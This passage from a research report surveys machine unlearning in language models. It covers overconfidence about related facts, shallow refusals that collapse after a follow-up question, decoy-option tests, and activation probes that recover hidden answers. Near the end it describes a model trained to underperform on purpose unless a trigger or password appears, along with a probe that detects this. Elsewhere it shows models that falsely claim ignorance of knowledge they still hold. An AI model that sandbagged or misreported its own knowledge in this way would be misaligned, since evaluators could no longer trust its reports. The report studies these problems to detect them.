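No published study appears to have directly measured whether unlearned models are overconfident about related people and topics. Several studies have found that these models do worse on subjects close to the forgotten one, but they didn't record how confident the models were in their wrong answers. Overconfidence is therefore a hypothesis, with good reasons to suspect it and a little evidence against it.

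### Degrees of relatedness

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget where Benedetto Varchi, a historian of Renaissance Florence, was born. Some facts are more closely related to his birthplace than others.

| Relation to Varchi | Example question |
|---|---|
| The same person | Who commissioned his history of Florence? |
| Someone directly linked to him | When did his patron, Cosimo I de' Medici, become duke? |
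| A similar stranger | Where was Petrarch born? |
| The wider subject | What did Renaissance humanists study? |

*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) distinguishes people directly connected to the forgotten person from those who only share a context, as Varchi and Petrarch do. It also describes neighbours that resemble the forgotten question only in form. For example, "Where was Marie Curie born?" has matching wording but nothing to do with Florence. The paper cites earlier work that found these questions were the most affected when a method trains on question-answer pairs.

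### Why confidence could go wrong nearby

A step of gradient difference changes parameters that many questions share. Write $g_f$ for the gradient of the forgotten answer's log-probability, $g_r$ for that of a retained answer, and $g'$ for that of a related answer $y'$ to question $x'$. For a small step of size $\eta$, with $\lambda$ as the weight of the retain term,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x') \approx -\eta\, g_f \cdot g' + \eta\lambda\, g_r \cdot g'$$

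The first term lowers the related answer's probability when $g_f$ and $g'$ point in similar directions, which is likely if the model uses the same parameters for both questions. The second term offsets this only if the retained question also resembles the related one.

The retain set often doesn't cover related people and topics. For its experiments on famous people, *GONE* (2026) builds the retain set entirely from general tests of reasoning, truthfulness, factual knowledge and fluency. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) note in *RippleBench* that researchers usually take the retain set from a generic benchmark such as MMLU. TOFU is more protective, since its retain set contains the other invented authors.

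The formula covers only the probability of the right answer, but the model's confidence depends on which answers gain the probability that the right answer loses. One wrong answer may gain most of it, as in the example of Carmen Montenegro's genres. The model could then name Florence as Petrarch's birthplace with more confidence than it once had in the correct answer, Arezzo.

Other methods could instead make models underconfident about related people. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" also gave that reply to common-sense questions, so such a model might decline to answer a question about Petrarch that it could answer correctly.

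### How benchmarks test neighbours

Real-World Knowledge Unlearning (RWKU), a benchmark about famous people, has 11,379 questions on what *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) describes as knowledge adjacent to the target, such as the person's works or associated entities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that the benchmark covers 100 people, while *SHRED* reports 200.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) explains that RWKU scores these answers with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the right answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. If the right answer is "The Shining", both "Misery" and "I don't know" score zero, so RWKU's neighbour score can't reveal overconfidence.

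*PRMU* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, chooses five neighbours for each person with a formula:

$$s = N_1 + N_2 - \Delta N_3 - \Delta N_4 + N_5$$

$N_1$ is 1 if the two people share an occupation, and $N_2$ is 1 if they share a nationality. $\Delta N_3$ and $\Delta N_4$ are the differences in birth year and popularity, and $N_5$ is the similarity of their pictures, all scaled from 0 to 1. Two Italian actors of similar age and fame, with a picture similarity of 0.7, might score $1 + 1 - 0.1 - 0.2 + 0.7 = 2.4$. One of them and the French director of all his films might score only 0.4. The formula thus favours similar strangers over people who worked together, whereas RWKU focuses on the target's own works and associates, so a model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

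### What happens close to the forgotten subject

The early evidence came from a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, using text in which generic content replaced the books' names and terms. They found little damage to its general abilities. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) then tested related subjects and found that the model had become significantly less familiar with English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. "Familiarity" was GPT-4's rating of how well the model continued a text on the subject, so the result concerns neither accuracy nor confidence. The same model answered short trivia questions about Harry Potter better than the original Llama-2-7B-Chat did.

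Rinberg and colleagues measured accuracy over a much wider range of distances. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each using text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote five four-option questions per article, and 352,961 questions remained after filtering. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the nearest articles include those on weaponised anthrax and the bacterium that causes the disease. Some matches are less sensible, such as the articles on the colour orange and an album called Agent Orange that were matched to the herbicide Agent Orange.

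With all eight unlearning methods tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell most near the unlearning target and recovered with distance, though much less with some methods than others. Accuracy recovered smoothly with erasure of language memory (ELM), while gradient difference and tamper attack resistance (TAR) caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same methods on MMLU had reported minimal loss. The accuracy curves were nearly identical on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, so the method seems to matter more than the model.

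Accuracy fell much less on the closest Wikipedia questions than on WMDP itself. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings rather than concepts. The generated questions may also be easier, since the original model was consistently accurate on them, and a damaged model would lose fewer easy answers.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested free-text answers in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They extracted keywords from harmful passages in the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. For a passage on how to mix explosives, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10. In one result, 75.2% of these questions got the lowest rating, although the original model could answer them. The figure was 98.7% for questions on more distant subjects, but a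 search procedure had looked for questions that the unlearned model would fail, so this isn't an estimate of how often users would see failures.

The answers rated lowest for quality were typically incomplete or gibberish. This suggests a different problem from overconfidence, because a user is unlikely to believe an answer that makes no sense.

### Probabilities for people no model was taught

For Kaleem's control people, whom no model had learned about, NPO put the true city 10 to 17 nats below the retrained reference. RMU put it only 1.2 nats below, and the interval around that drop includes zero, so RMU may have had no effect.

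The model knew nothing about the controls, so NPO can't have removed any knowledge about them. A stranger's true city is effectively a random one of the twelve, so the average log-probability reflects how NPO changed the probabilities of city names in general. NPO may have made all twelve cities improbable after a phrase like "was born in the city of", so that the model continues with some other word. Or it may have put nearly all the probability on one city, which would be extreme overconfidence about strangers. An average log-probability can't distinguish these cases, but the probability of the model's top answer would.

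When Kaleem let NPO change only the last of Qwen3-0.6B's 28 layers and the final normalisation step, the log-probability of the true city for the control people fell by about 21 nats, compared with 10 to 15 nats when NPO could change the whole model. The lower layers still processed each name as before, so the damage to the control people came entirely from changes to the last layer and the normalisation step. The last layer presumably responded to the sentence template that all 156 people share. This would fit a finding cited by Bushipaka and colleagues that unlearning does the most damage to questions with the same form.

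### Related facts that give the forgotten one away

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured confidence on related facts in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, though their aim was to find out whether someone could work out a forgotten fact from the facts a model still holds. For example, a model that no longer knows that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still know that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters.

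They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation, an object and an uncertainty score. To get the score, they asked the model whether the relation holds, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They then applied temperature scaling to the three probabilities and computed their entropy $H$ in bits.

Starting from the forgotten fact's subject, they collected facts for which "Yes" was the top answer and $H$ was at most 1, and kept the chains of up to three steps that reached the object. This is a lenient limit, since a fact can pass it with a "Yes" probability of only 50%. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how well the forgotten fact followed from the collected facts alone. With $f$ for this rating, and $G$ and $G'$ for the collected facts before and after unlearning, the effectiveness score is

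$$UES = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(G) - f(G')}{f(G)}\right]$$

If the rating drops from 5 to 2, the fact contributes 0.6.

Wei and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to 200 facts from an encyclopaedic database, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In most settings, the effectiveness score was at least 20% lower when they also counted related facts. When they trained NPO on sentences with LoRA, the score on Llama fell from 0.181 for the forgotten facts alone to 0.010 with related facts included.

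In one case, a model had to forget that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Its entropy on that fact rose from 0.252 to 1.127, so the fact looked forgotten. But the model still linked the architects to Brookfield Office Properties and still affirmed that this company owns the building. A judge could infer the supposedly forgotten fact from these two links.

The model also became less certain of the supporting facts in this case, with entropies rising from 0.134 to 0.512 and from 0.110 to 0.441. For the first fact, the probability of "Yes" fell from about 98% to about 90%. Wei and colleagues describe five such cases in detail, with eight supporting facts in all, and the entropy rose for every one, meaning confidence fell. These entropies are the closest thing to a direct measurement of confidence in related facts.

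It is weak evidence against overconfidence, however. The cases show only facts that the model still affirmed, so they exclude any fact it had started to deny with high confidence. Wei and colleagues measured calibration only before unlearning, when temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.475 to 0.031 on Llama and from 0.083 to 0.067 on Qwen. Unlearning may have changed how well those adjusted probabilities match accuracy.

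Their examples also show that a model can be confidently wrong about related places without unlearning. One model, apparently before unlearning, agreed that Concord is the capital of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Its entropy was 0.268, which means a "Yes" probability of about 96%, but the county seat is Charlotte. Someone who saw this error only after unlearning might wrongly blame the unlearning, so a test has to compare models on the same questions.

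Wei and colleagues asked about 2,000 facts that were within three steps of the forgotten ones but didn't help to infer them. They measured how often the top answer stayed the same after unlearning. This agreement was lowest, at 14.5%, for the SCRUB method on Llama, while MMLU accuracy went from 0.633 to 0.638. Agreement fell partly because the model didn't always answer in the required format. The measure also treats a change from "Yes" to "Unknown" the same as one from "Yes" to "No", although the first could be appropriate caution and the second a confident mistake.

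To stop a model from inferring forgotten facts, a developer has to deliberately weaken related facts too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* tried this on Gemma4-31B, using gradient ascent on 100 target facts and all the supporting facts its search had found. Agreement on nearby facts was then 0.000. Random guessing would produce some agreement, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Its score on a reasoning test also fell to zero, but its MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 0.760 to 0.738.

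A more selective version removed only enough facts to break every chain, choosing the set with the lowest total model confidence, so it tends to spare the facts the model is surest of. Agreement was 0.905 with this version, and forgetting was still better than when only the targets were removed (0.690 against 0.552 on a revised effectiveness score).

The right calibration on related facts therefore depends partly on the purpose of unlearning. The ideal in the first section of this report, where related knowledge stays exactly as it was, leaves the chains of inference intact. *Position* (2026) argues that this is legitimate because, if the remaining training data contains the information, a retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should both be able to use it. But someone trying to keep a model from helping to make a weapon would want those chains broken, even if that damaged some related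 knowledge.

### How to test the hypothesis

The most relevant measurement of fabrication comes from Ye and colleagues, who counted fabricated answers to questions unrelated to the forgotten people. Methods that train on invented facts increased fabrication the most relative to the amount of forgetting. Counting fabricated answers to questions about the forgotten people's colleagues, while also recording the model's confidence, would come closer to showing whether unlearned models are overconfident about related people.

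The quickest test would reuse Rinberg and colleagues' questions, which come with a ready measure of distance, and the public unlearned models that they tested. Let $A(\theta, c)$ be a model's accuracy on topic $c$, and $C(\theta, c)$ its average confidence. The change in overconfidence at distance $x$ from the target is then

$$O(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c:\,d(c)=x}\left[\big(C - A\big)(\theta_{unl}, c) - \big(C - A\big)(\theta_{ref}, c)\right]$$

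where $\theta_{unl}$ is the unlearned model and $\theta_{ref}$ the original. Suppose accuracy near the target falls from 80% to 60%. If average confidence falls from 82% to 75%, overconfidence rises from 2 points to 15, so $O$ is 13 points. If confidence falls to 62%, $O$ is zero and the model has lost knowledge without becoming overconfident. The hypothesis predicts that $O$ is positive near the target and shrinks with distance. There are about 2,600 questions at each step of the benchmark's distance ranking, so chance would move accuracy at any step by only about one percentage point.

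That test has no retrained reference, and its multiple-choice format would not reveal whether a model invents facts in free text. A fuller experiment would use invented people with invented connections, such as a novelist, her editor, and a second novelist who never met either of them. The original model would learn about all of them, and the reference model about everyone except the novelist to be forgotten. The retain set for unlearning would contain only half of the related people, to test whether unlearning does more harm to answers about the other half. Questions about another group, whom no model learned about, would show how readily each model invents facts.

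Researchers would ask for free-text answers and sort them into correct answers, plausible false ones, admissions of ignorance and incoherent text. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) is a starting point because it scores recall separately from plausible errors, but it groups incoherent text with off-topic fabrication. These would need separate categories here because only the fabrication is likely to mislead a user. Each answer would also need a confidence score, from P(True) or from agreement between repeated samples.

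The result can't be interpreted without the reference. An unlearned model that fabricated answers about strangers as often as Yuan and colleagues' retrained model did would be unreliable, but unlearning wouldn't have made it worse. A higher rate of confident false answers than the reference gives, concentrated among people close to the forgotten one, would support the hypothesis. With accuracy near 50%, a 5-point accuracy difference between two models would be twice its standard error with about 800 questions per group, though more would be needed if many of the questions concern the same person.

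## Can an unlearned model say which questions it can no longer answer?

The evidence so far suggests that unlearned models mostly can't say which questions they can no longer answer. Some almost never admit ignorance about the forgotten facts. Others have learned to decline, but they stop refusing when the user asks again, or they still pick the right answer from a list. Most of this evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who tested nine unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, and five of them on a second model, with WMDP's biology material as the forget set.

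### What honest unlearning requires

Under Gu and colleagues' definition of honest unlearning, a model must remain as capable on the retain set as it was before, and as honest about what it knows. On the forget set, it must lose the knowledge, acknowledge that it lacks it, and continue to do so when the question is asked in another form.

An unlearned model counts as dishonest on the forget set if it confidently reconstructs forgotten content, invents a substitute for it, or expresses uncertainty once and then abandons it after a rewording or a mild follow-up. Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model fails this standard by design, because its training replaced the real facts with plausible alternatives.

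Four measures test the second part of the definition.

| Measure | What the model sees | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | A free-text question about forgotten material | A refusal or a statement of uncertainty |
| Rejection rate after two rounds | The same question, then a question about whether it really doesn't know | A refusal that survives the second question |
| Choose-IDK rate | A four-option question with "I don't know" added as option E | Choosing E |
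| Choose-other rate | The same question with an irrelevant sentence as option E | Choosing E |

An honestly unlearned model would score high on the first three and close to zero on the last.

### Refusing once and refusing twice

To measure the rejection rate, Gu and colleagues asked models about 1,200 free-text questions drawn from WMDP, each with and without an instruction to refuse when unsure. They detected refusals by matching text patterns such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer". When a model refused, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and told it to reply only yes or no. They counted a "yes" or another refusal as standing by the first reply. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

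| Method | Refused at first | Refused in both rounds | Share of refusals that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| BLUR, a variant of RMU | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| Maximum entropy | 3.58% | 3.10% | 87% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |

RMU didn't make the model more likely to admit ignorance. The gap between 1.36% and 1.85% is only about six questions, which means little given the detector's error rate. When checked against GPT-4.1-mini's judgements of 4,000 responses, the detector wrongly flagged 2.3% of non-refusals as refusals. Both models may have refused almost no questions, and RMU's 14% in the last column is based on about 16 refusals.

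Further training on refusals raised the first-round refusal rate to 63.41%, but more than half of those refusals disappeared after one mild follow-up. Gu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model's refusals shallow.

The wording of the training data may also explain part of the drop. Gu and colleagues' refusal set pairs questions with ten stock replies, one of which is "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." This reply declines a topic without claiming ignorance, so a model that gives it could truthfully answer "no" when the user asks whether it really doesn't know. The scoring is also ambiguous, because the detector treats a bare "No." as a refusal and the paper doesn't explain how that reply was scored in the second round. Asking the original question again in different words would have avoided both problems.

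Refusal training without RMU made the second model refuse 15.01% of questions, and only 35.46% of those refusals survived. The caption identifies this model as Llama-3-8B, but the text identifies it as Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score of 63.8 fits Llama, which Wei and colleagues measured at 63.3.

In a separate test, Gu and colleagues showed this model its own multiple-choice answers and invited it to reconsider. It kept all of them but abandoned about two thirds of its free-text refusals. A model that repeated whatever choice it saw would also keep all its answers, so this result doesn't prove firm knowledge.

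### The decoy test

Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option seems to give a model an easy way to indicate that it can't answer. After unlearning with NPO, the second model chose this option for 71.01% of forgotten questions, up from 12.14% before, which looks like a large gain in self-knowledge.

Gu and colleagues then replaced "I don't know" in position E with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California". The NPO model chose this decoy 71.12% of the time. The SimNPO model chose E about equally often whether it held "I don't know" (57.17%) or the decoy (57.23%). The gradient difference model hardly ever chose E, whether it held "I don't know" (0.90%) or the decoy (0.82%). The content of the option made almost no difference to any of these three models. The original model did respond to the content, choosing the decoy only 2.36% of the time.

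A second control moved the extra option to a random position among A to E, so a model that picks a letter regardless of the options would choose the extra one 20% of the time.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| Refusal training | 22.36% | 19.61% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |
| SimNPO | 20.77% | 19.87% |
| Gradient difference | 19.71% | 17.88% |
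| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |

If the test used all 1,273 biology questions, chance alone would move the difference between the two columns by about 1.5 percentage points. NPO's gap of 1.6 points is about that size, RMU's gap of 2.8 points is borderline, and only the original model's gap of 6.2 points is clearly larger. Unlearning therefore seems to have weakened the one sign that these models understood the option, probably because they were choosing almost at random. The low first-token entropy of the gradient-based models supports the same conclusion, since they favoured a few tokens whatever the question.

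Even a large gap wouldn't show self-knowledge. Zephyr-7B answers 64.7% of these questions correctly before unlearning, so an ideal model would choose "I don't know" on most of the other 35.3%. A model that chose it on a random 35.3% of all the questions would have the same two rates. Gu and colleagues don't report how often each model chose it on questions it would otherwise get wrong, which would distinguish the ideal model from the random one.

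They tested how much the format matters by repeating the questions with different line breaks, capital letters and option labels. After RMU and refusal training, the model chose "I don't know" 19.26% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 22.67 points across formats. The original model chose it 3.30% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.12 points. Some of this variation is legitimate, because one format tells the model to choose E if it isn't confident, and an honest model should respond to that. But a standard deviation larger than the average suggests that the format of the prompt influenced the choice at least as much as the question did.

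### Declining an answer that the model still has

"I don't know" is a claim about the model, and the claim can be false. After refusal training alone, the second model still got 70.7% of WMDP's biology questions right. Suppose it either knows an answer or guesses among four options. If $k$ is the share it knows,

$$0.707 = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

which gives $k \approx 0.61$. If this model said "I don't know" to every question, about 61% of those statements would be false. For the RMU model, whose accuracy Dang and colleagues measured at 28.8%, $k$ is about 0.05. It could truthfully say "I don't know" to about 95% of the questions, but it refused 1.36% of them. The first model denies knowledge it has, while the second rarely admits to lacking knowledge it has lost. Neither model's words match what it can do.

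The calculation exaggerates somewhat, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it. A person may fail to recall a drug's name and still spot it in a list, and some wrong options are easy to eliminate without knowing the subject. So a score above 25% doesn't prove that a free-text "I don't know" was false. But refusal training moved the multiple-choice score by only 0.4 points, so the model could still recognise nearly all the answers it could before.

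Similar results come from models that handle images as well as text. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, used invented people with portraits and biographies. Their definition, which they call honest ignorance, has three conditions:

- When the model has to choose among options, the right answer should have no advantage, but it shouldn't come last either, as it can after over-suppression.
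- The model should decline questions about forgotten people without inventing answers.
- It should go on answering other questions as before.

One of the tested methods leaves the knowledge in place and steers the model's activations toward refusal. It did well on the usual measures, but when the model couldn't refuse and had to pick an option, it chose the right answer 45.83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Methods that only lower the answer's probability had the opposite fault. They did poorly at acknowledging that the information was unavailable. GPT-4o-mini rated this on a scale that goes up to 5, and NPO scored 0.14 on Qwen3-VL-8B.

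Chen, Wen and colleagues also tested their method, which trains forgetting and refusal with separate losses, by removing each loss in turn. Without the forgetting loss, the model's refusals still scored 4.10 out of 5, but it chose the right answer on 50% of forced choices. A judge who read only the replies would have seen little wrong. Without the refusal loss, the refusal score was 1.09, but the model had forgotten little and still chose the right answer 58.33% of the time. This version therefore can't show how a model that truly lacked the knowledge would reply.

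In one experiment, forgetting does seem to lead a model to admit ignorance. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) generated several hundred multiple-choice questions about each of a few historical figures. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give every option the same probability on these questions, while keeping its original probabilities on questions about other people. The training data contained no refusals, but the model then declined 92.72% of free-text questions about the forgotten people. Asked where Benedetto Varchi was born, it replied that it couldn't find any information on him. A model trained on substitute facts answered New York City.

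This result came partly from tuning for refusal. Sun and colleagues had the model write a passage about the person after each pass through the data, and adjusted the learning rate so that it would reply that it had no information. It also matters that their questions name a person, because chat models often learn in ordinary training to decline when they don't recognise a name. Flattening the options may have made Varchi look unfamiliar. A WMDP question about a laboratory technique may contain no name to trigger that response, which could be why RMU models rarely decline.

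A model that never learned a fact won't necessarily admit that it doesn't know it, either. Yuan and colleagues found that a retrained reference model for TOFU mostly invented answers. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), a gold-standard model for TOFU answered a question about one forgotten author with meaningless repetition. This is a single example from one Llama-2-7B model, but it fits the pattern that a model with no information about a question needs some other training before it will say so.

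### Self-checks on the facts a model keeps

Self-knowledge on the forget set is of little use if the model also starts to doubt or refuse what it still knows. Gu and colleagues check for this by having a model judge its own common-sense answers, and they report an agreement rate, which is just the share of those answers that the model approves. The rate changed by only a few points on Zephyr-7B.

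The results on the second model show how little this rate says about justified confidence.

| Model | Approved its own answers | General questions right | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86.2% | 1,720 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 95.2% | 1,704 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 83.6% | 505 | 46.2 |
| NPO | 6.4% | 519 | 50.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.6% | 39 | 55.8 |

After unlearning with gradient difference, the model lost about 70% of its correct general-knowledge answers but approved its own answers almost as often as before. The approvals come from a different set of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model's judgments of its own answers did not adjust to the loss. The SimNPO model followed instructions on the common-sense test only 0.8% of the time, so its 0.6% approval rate probably reflects a failure to produce anything the scorer could read as "yes",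 not doubt about its answers.

The second retain-side measure tests whether misleading examples sway a model. Gu and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt in which the right answer was always A, then asked 1,928 reasoning questions whose right answer was never A. With $a$ for accuracy after normal examples and $a'$ for accuracy after misleading ones, the loss is

$$Inc = \frac{a - a'}{a}$$

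and the score is 1 minus the average loss over two versions of the test, with and without written-out reasoning. RMU left the score about where it was (51.60%, compared with 53.37%), and RMU with refusal training raised it to 67.47%. Because the loss is relative, a weaker model can look more robust. One that drops from 60% to 30% loses half its accuracy, while one that drops from 25% to 24% loses only 4% and scores much better. In any case, the test measures resistance to a bad pattern and not awareness of what the model knows.

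Refusals can also spread to questions the model should answer. After refusal training, Zephyr-7B followed instructions on the common-sense test 26.6% of the time, down from 99.0%, although its MMLU score fell by only one point. When Chen, Wen and colleagues removed the part of their method that protects retained knowledge, the model got a perfect refusal score on the forgotten people but also refused every retained question.

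Methods that better protect the knowledge a model should keep do much less harm. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer "No idea" on forgotten topics, then asked 400 questions about neighbouring topics in ten wordings each. Only 4.2% of replies were refusals or strings of refusal words, ranging from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. These 400 questions were part of the retain data used in training, so the rate is probably higher for neighbouring questions that weren't in the training data.

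Gu and colleagues' results come only from the hazardous biology questions of one benchmark, WMDP, and from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. WMDP has no reference model retrained without the biology papers, so nobody knows how often such a model would say "I don't know". Larger models may be better at admitting ignorance before unlearning, and may keep more of that ability afterwards.

### Is refusal all a deployer needs?

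A developer might reasonably object that self-knowledge is irrelevant if the aim is to keep dangerous or confidential facts from users. A model that reliably declines to answer achieves that aim, even if it still contains the facts.

Sometimes a model needs to keep knowledge that it should withhold from certain users. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2024) describes a company whose model should answer its employees but withhold the same facts from outside consultants. Takashiro and colleagues trained models to reply "forgot" when the prompt marks the answer as something to forget. On questions about real authors, Llama-2-7B gave that reply 85% of the time when it should have, and answered 80% of the other questions correctly. The model still computes the right answer internally and replaces it only in the last layer, so they describe it as pretending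 to forget. That may suit a company that controls access to the model.

The objection holds where the developer controls the interface and the refusals are reliable. The refusals that Gu and colleagues measured weren't reliable, since a yes-or-no question undid more than half of them and a list of options got around them altogether. Refusal is also not enough for a person who has asked a company to delete their data, because the data still influences the model.

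Refusal training does not help with the side effects of unlearning either. It teaches a model to decline the kinds of question in its refusal data, but Rinberg and colleagues found that unlearning also damages answers on nearby subjects, which nobody has trained the model to decline. A user who asks about ordinary virology therefore needs a model that can recognise the gaps unlearning has left.

A model can withhold information without misleading anyone by replying "I can't discuss this," which accurately describes a policy. "I don't know" is a claim about the model's knowledge and may be false, so a deployer who wants only refusal can reserve that reply for cases where it's accurate.

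### Asking a model to predict its own failures

A more direct test would ask an unlearned model whether it knows the answer to a question before it answers. No published study appears to have done this, though a suitable method exists for ordinary models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ask a model each factual question in one conversation and, in a separate conversation, ask only whether it knows the answer. This stops the model from basing its judgement on an answer it has just written.

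If $H$ is the share of "yes" replies among questions the model gets right, and $F$ the share among those it gets wrong, the score is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Zero means that the "yes" replies carry no information, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate. A model that says "yes" to everything gets no credit, whereas a simple count of matches would reward it. Gemini 3 Flash said "yes" to 96.34% of questions and had the highest match rate among the commercial models, 90.71%, but its $d'$ was only 0.68.

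This score would fall, indicating a loss of self-knowledge, even if the model's "yes" replies didn't change. Suppose that before unlearning a model says "yes" to 80% of the questions it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, so that $d' = 1.09$. Unlearning then makes it fail some questions it used to get right, but it still says "yes" to 80% of them. If these make up half of its wrong answers, $F$ rises from 40% to 60% and $d'$ falls to 0.59.

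Small models have little self-knowledge to lose, however. Before any special training, the five open models that Park and colleagues tested, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, scored between 0.04 and 0.64. The lowest, Gemma3 4B, got 48% of the questions right when it said it knew the answer and 46% when it said it didn't. In *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B proposed tasks that it judged it could or couldn't do, then judged them again. Its accuracy on this consistency test was 33.56%. Experiments on unlearned models of this size therefore need the same model's score before unlearning, or researchers will attribute an existing weakness to unlearning.

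The original model could also serve as a stricter control. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) counts a self-report as introspection only if it predicts the model's own probabilities better than a nearly identical model could. For an unlearned model, the original can be that nearly identical model. If the original predicts the unlearned model's failures at least as well as the unlearned model does, the unlearned model's reports reflect the general difficulty of the questions. The most informative questions would be on related subjects that unlearning damaged by accident, because a correct "no" on those subjects can't come from a phrase the model learned in refusal training.

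### Could a model report that it has been unlearned?

Unlearning leaves traces that an outside observer can find. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to distinguish models that had unlearned WMDP material from their originals. They tested four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, applying RMU and NPO separately to each. The classifier used either the models' written replies or their final activations. It could reach more than 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten subject, and larger models were easier to detect. A human reader might well have missed the difference in Yi-34B after RMU, because its replies to general-knowledge questions were still fluent, with perplexity indistinguishable from the original's.

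That shows the information exists, but a classifier trained on examples from both models has an advantage the model itself lacks. No published study appears to have asked unlearned models whether knowledge was removed from them, or which subjects are missing.

The closest evidence concerns models that have gained a behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarises studies in which models that had learned a rule or policy from training examples could sometimes describe it. In other studies it summarises, models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. It also cites a study that found the advantage of self-reports came largely from similarity between models. Unlearning is a harder case because the model would have to report something that is no longer there.

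A correct report wouldn't be enough to settle the question. Besides accuracy and grounding, Lindsey requires that a model's description of its internal state can't be inferred from what it has already written. He gives the example of a model that concludes it has been jailbroken because its earlier replies look strange. An unlearned model could similarly infer that it can't answer questions about anthrax after responding to one with a line of repeated words.

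To test this fairly, researchers would ask the unlearned model, at the start of a new conversation, which subjects it can no longer answer questions about. They would compare its replies with those of the original model and of a third model, fine-tuned for the same number of steps on harmless text. The third model matters because any fine-tuning might make a model more likely to agree that someone has altered it.

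## What do a model's activations show that it still recognises?

An unlearned model's outputs don't reliably show what it still knows, so several studies examine its activations instead. Their results conflict on whether the forgotten answers remain there, even for the same unlearning method, because the studies look for different things at different layers and use different baselines. Nearly all of them look only for the answers, but a model may also have an internal signal of whether it knows something. Only one study appears to have checked whether unlearning changes that signal.

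### A recognition test borrowed from lie detection

The Concealed Information Test is a forensic method for finding out what a suspect knows without a confession. The examiner presents the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this method into the Probe of Internal Recognition, which uses a model's activations to identify the answer the model treats as correct.

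The method starts with a set $K$ of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. For question $q$ with $k$ options, $x_{q,j}$ stands for the activations at the last token of option $j$ in a chosen layer, and $c$ marks the right option. The average difference between the right option and its decoys gives the recognition direction:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq c} x_{q,j}\right)$$

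On a new question, option $j$ gets the score $r_j = x_{q,j} \cdot w$, and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises. For example, if historical fiction scores 3.0 for Carmen Montenegro's genre and the other options score below 1, the model counts as recognising historical fiction even if it replies "romance". If unlearning leaves all four scores between 0.7 and 1.0, the top option is close to a random pick. Recognition is the share of questions on which the top option is right, so random guessing among four options would give 0.25.

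The baseline is recognition on questions that the model doesn't know. A question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the option order, which random guessing would achieve on about one in 256 four-option questions. Across eight models, the baseline was between 0.28 and 0.40. It is above chance probably because this strict rule counts partly known questions as unknown.

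The probe recovers hidden answers well. Dingeto trained gemma-2-9b, an openly available model, to underperform on purpose unless the prompt contained a trigger. On the questions it deliberately got wrong, recognition was 0.85, against a baseline of 0.30. Recognition was 0.93 for a model that other researchers had trained to answer properly only when given a password. In one test, ten known questions were enough to reach 0.82.

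The model seems to use the recognition direction when it answers. Adding $w$ to the activations of a wrong option made gemma-2-9b choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size.

### Recognition after unlearning

| Model | Unlearned with | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b | RMU | WMDP | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| gemma-2-9b | RMU, cybersecurity only | Biology | 0.91 | 0.68 |
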